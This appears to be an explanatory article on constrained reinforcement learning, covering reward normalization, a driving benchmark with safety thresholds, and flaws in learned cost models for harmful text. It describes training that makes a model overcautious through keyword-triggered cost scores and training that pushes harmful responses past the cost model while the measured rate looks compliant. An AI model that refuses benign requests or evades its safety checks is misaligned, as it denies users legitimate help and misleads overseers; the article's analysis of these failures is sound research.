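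Whatever this choice, adding first also makes the effective weight on the cost change from group to group. If every response in a group has the same main reward, only the cost varies, so $\sigma_S$ equals $\lambda\sigma_c$ and the effective weight is exactly 1, however small λ is. In a group where the main reward varies a lot, the same λ may have almost no effect. Dual ascent can compensate for a weight that is always too large by the same factor, but not for this variation.

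This probably explains a result from a small test in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping its battery charged. With fixed weights and adding before normalizing, even a weight of 0.01 on lava reduced lava visits almost to the minimum. Normalizing first gave smoother control and a higher success rate.

The researchers then set two limits: the agent could touch lava at most 1% of the time and have a low battery at most 1% of the time. When they normalized first, both frequencies rose towards the limits as the multipliers adjusted, and training varied less between seeds. When they added first, both frequencies fell close to zero early on and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. The effective weights were larger and noisier, and at one point the weights on the goal and on lava switched order.

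Normalizing first doesn't keep the trade-off between the original scores constant either. If one response in a group of 16 violates the constraint, the group's violation scores have a standard deviation of 0.24, so the violation lowers that response's advantage by about 4λ relative to the others. If eight responses violate it, the reduction is only 2λ. Penalizing rare violations more heavily may be useful, but it is another reason not to interpret λ as a fixed penalty per violation.

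### Driving with three constraints

The main experiment uses NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark built from recorded traffic. A vision-language model with three billion parameters plans the next four seconds of driving. Girgis and colleagues required it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the drivable area and keep to the correct direction of travel, each in at least 99% of scenes. The main reward averages progress, time to collision, comfort and lane keeping. The benchmark's overall score multiplies a similar average by the safety terms, so a single violation can reduce a scene's score to zero.

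The following results are for ordinary driving situations in the benchmark's difficult test set.

| Training method | No at-fault collision | Within drivable area | Correct direction | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Overall score as the reward | 89.7% | 80.0% | 94.7% | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Tuned fixed weights, normalizing first | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
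| Constraints, adding first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Constraints, normalizing first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

Both constrained methods raised the overall score of the model they started from, while every method with fixed weights or a single reward lowered it. Using the overall score as the reward did badly, probably because a model learns little from scenes where it scores zero whatever else it does. But the researchers tried only equal weights and one tuned set, so a thorough search might have found better weights.

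When constrained training added the rewards before normalizing them, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the model still missed the target and kept increasing its progress. With normalization first, the model responded within about 1,000 training steps, and the weight shifted to collisions when they later became more frequent.

Even the best model missed all three 99% targets on the test scenes. In a second test, which starts the car from slightly wrong positions, it met the three requirements in 85.3%, 83.0% and 89.7% of scenes. The collision target may have been impossible to meet on these scenes, since a rule-based planner with privileged information avoided at-fault collisions in only 94.4% of them in the first test and 88.1% in the second.

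The researchers also trained language models on school mathematics problems. They required 75%, 90% or 95% correct answers depending on the model's size, because the smaller models could not have met as high a threshold as the larger ones. The trained models met these thresholds on the training problems but fell slightly short on new ones. Fixed programs can check answers against a key, so the shortfall came from the change of problems and not from errors in scoring.

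Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that expressing thresholds as frequencies doesn't show the designer which ones are feasible together. They also warn that one infeasible constraint can halt progress on all the others. This can happen because the weights on the main reward and the constraints always sum to 1. Each weight is proportional to $e^{z}$, where z rises while its constraint is violated. If a main reward and two constraints all start at z = 0, each has a third of the weight. If one constraint is infeasible and its z reaches 5 while the others stay at 0, it has 98.7% of the weight and the other two have 0.7% each. The researchers suggest starting with loose thresholds and tightening them during training.

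### Thresholds on a learned cost

The programs that check for lava contact, lane position or correct arithmetic measure exactly what the designer specified. A cost model for harmful text is a neural network, so a threshold on its output limits harmful text only to the extent that the model scores it accurately.

Pandit and colleagues criticize the way Safe RLHF trains its cost model. With k responses to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so 100 responses give 4,950 comparisons and 100 labels. Even if all the responses are safe, the comparisons push up the cost scores of the least safe ones, and the labels may be too few to keep those scores below zero, the threshold for unsafe. They construct an example with five responses in which a safe one is scored as unsafe.

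They also found that the cost model reacts to keywords. A novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the response was to call a locksmith. The cost model scored this response at 0.80, which counts as unsafe. It also flagged a refusal that described social engineering as "dangerous and unethical". These errors make the trained model too cautious. The cost model can also miss harmful responses that lack the usual keywords, which is a more serious error.

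Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model on safety labels alone and report about 92% agreement with human judgements. People preferred their final model in about 60% of comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They were promoting a rival method and assembled the evaluation data themselves, so independent tests would be more convincing. Their results also don't directly measure how often a Safe RLHF model that meets its threshold would fail to meet it if people scored the same responses.

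Training can make a cost model's errors worse. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are harmful and the cost model misses one in ten of these, so it flags 9% of all responses. A developer sets a threshold of 1% on flagged responses. Training removes most of the flagged responses but doesn't penalize the missed 1%, so about 2% of responses are still harmful when the model appears to meet the threshold. If the harmful responses that escape detection also score well for helpfulness, training makes them more common, and the real rate can rise while the measured rate stays at 1%. A KL penalty slows this process but doesn't correct the cost model.

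The same cost model therefore can't confirm that training worked. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes an early version of Safe RLHF, shows that the distribution of costs shifted downwards after fine-tuning, but the cost model itself produced those scores. The human evaluations by Dai and colleagues are better evidence that harm decreased, although harm can decrease without meeting a particular limit.

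New kinds of prompt can also make a cost model unreliable. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) learns constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour and reports fewer violations after the dangerous areas in a text-based navigation task moved. Moving these areas is a much simpler change than a user inventing a new way to disguise a harmful request.

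A developer can check whether the final model meets a threshold by asking people to label a fresh random sample of its responses. If the limit is 1% harmful responses and people find none in a sample of 300, the developer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below the limit, since a model at exactly 1% would produce such a sample only about 5% of the time. The result applies only to prompts like those in the sample, and only if the labels are right.
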